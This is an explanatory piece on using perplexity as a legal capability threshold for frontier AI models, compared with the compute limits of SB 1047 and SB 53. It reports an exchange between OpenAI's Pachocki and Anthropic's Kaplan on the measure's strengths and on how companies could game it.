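OpenAI favours perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as a measure of capability. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in two and the word after that one in eight, the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is one in four, and the perplexity is four. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower score means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most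 of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so perplexity tracks the progress that matters most. Pachocki also published the company's own figures.

Perplexity has an advantage over the operation counts in SB 1047 and SB 53. If somebody finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computing power, the model may fall below a threshold of 10^26 operations, but its perplexity will still measure how good it is.

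Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He calls the score an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the second stage of training, in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Perplexity measures the raw model before this stage.

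If two companies started from the same raw model and one then spent months training its copy to break into computers, both models would still have the same official score. A company just short of the limit could stop improving its raw model and put the computing power into reinforcement learning instead, without having to show anybody its safeguards. Kaplan nevertheless published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with other companies on shared measures.
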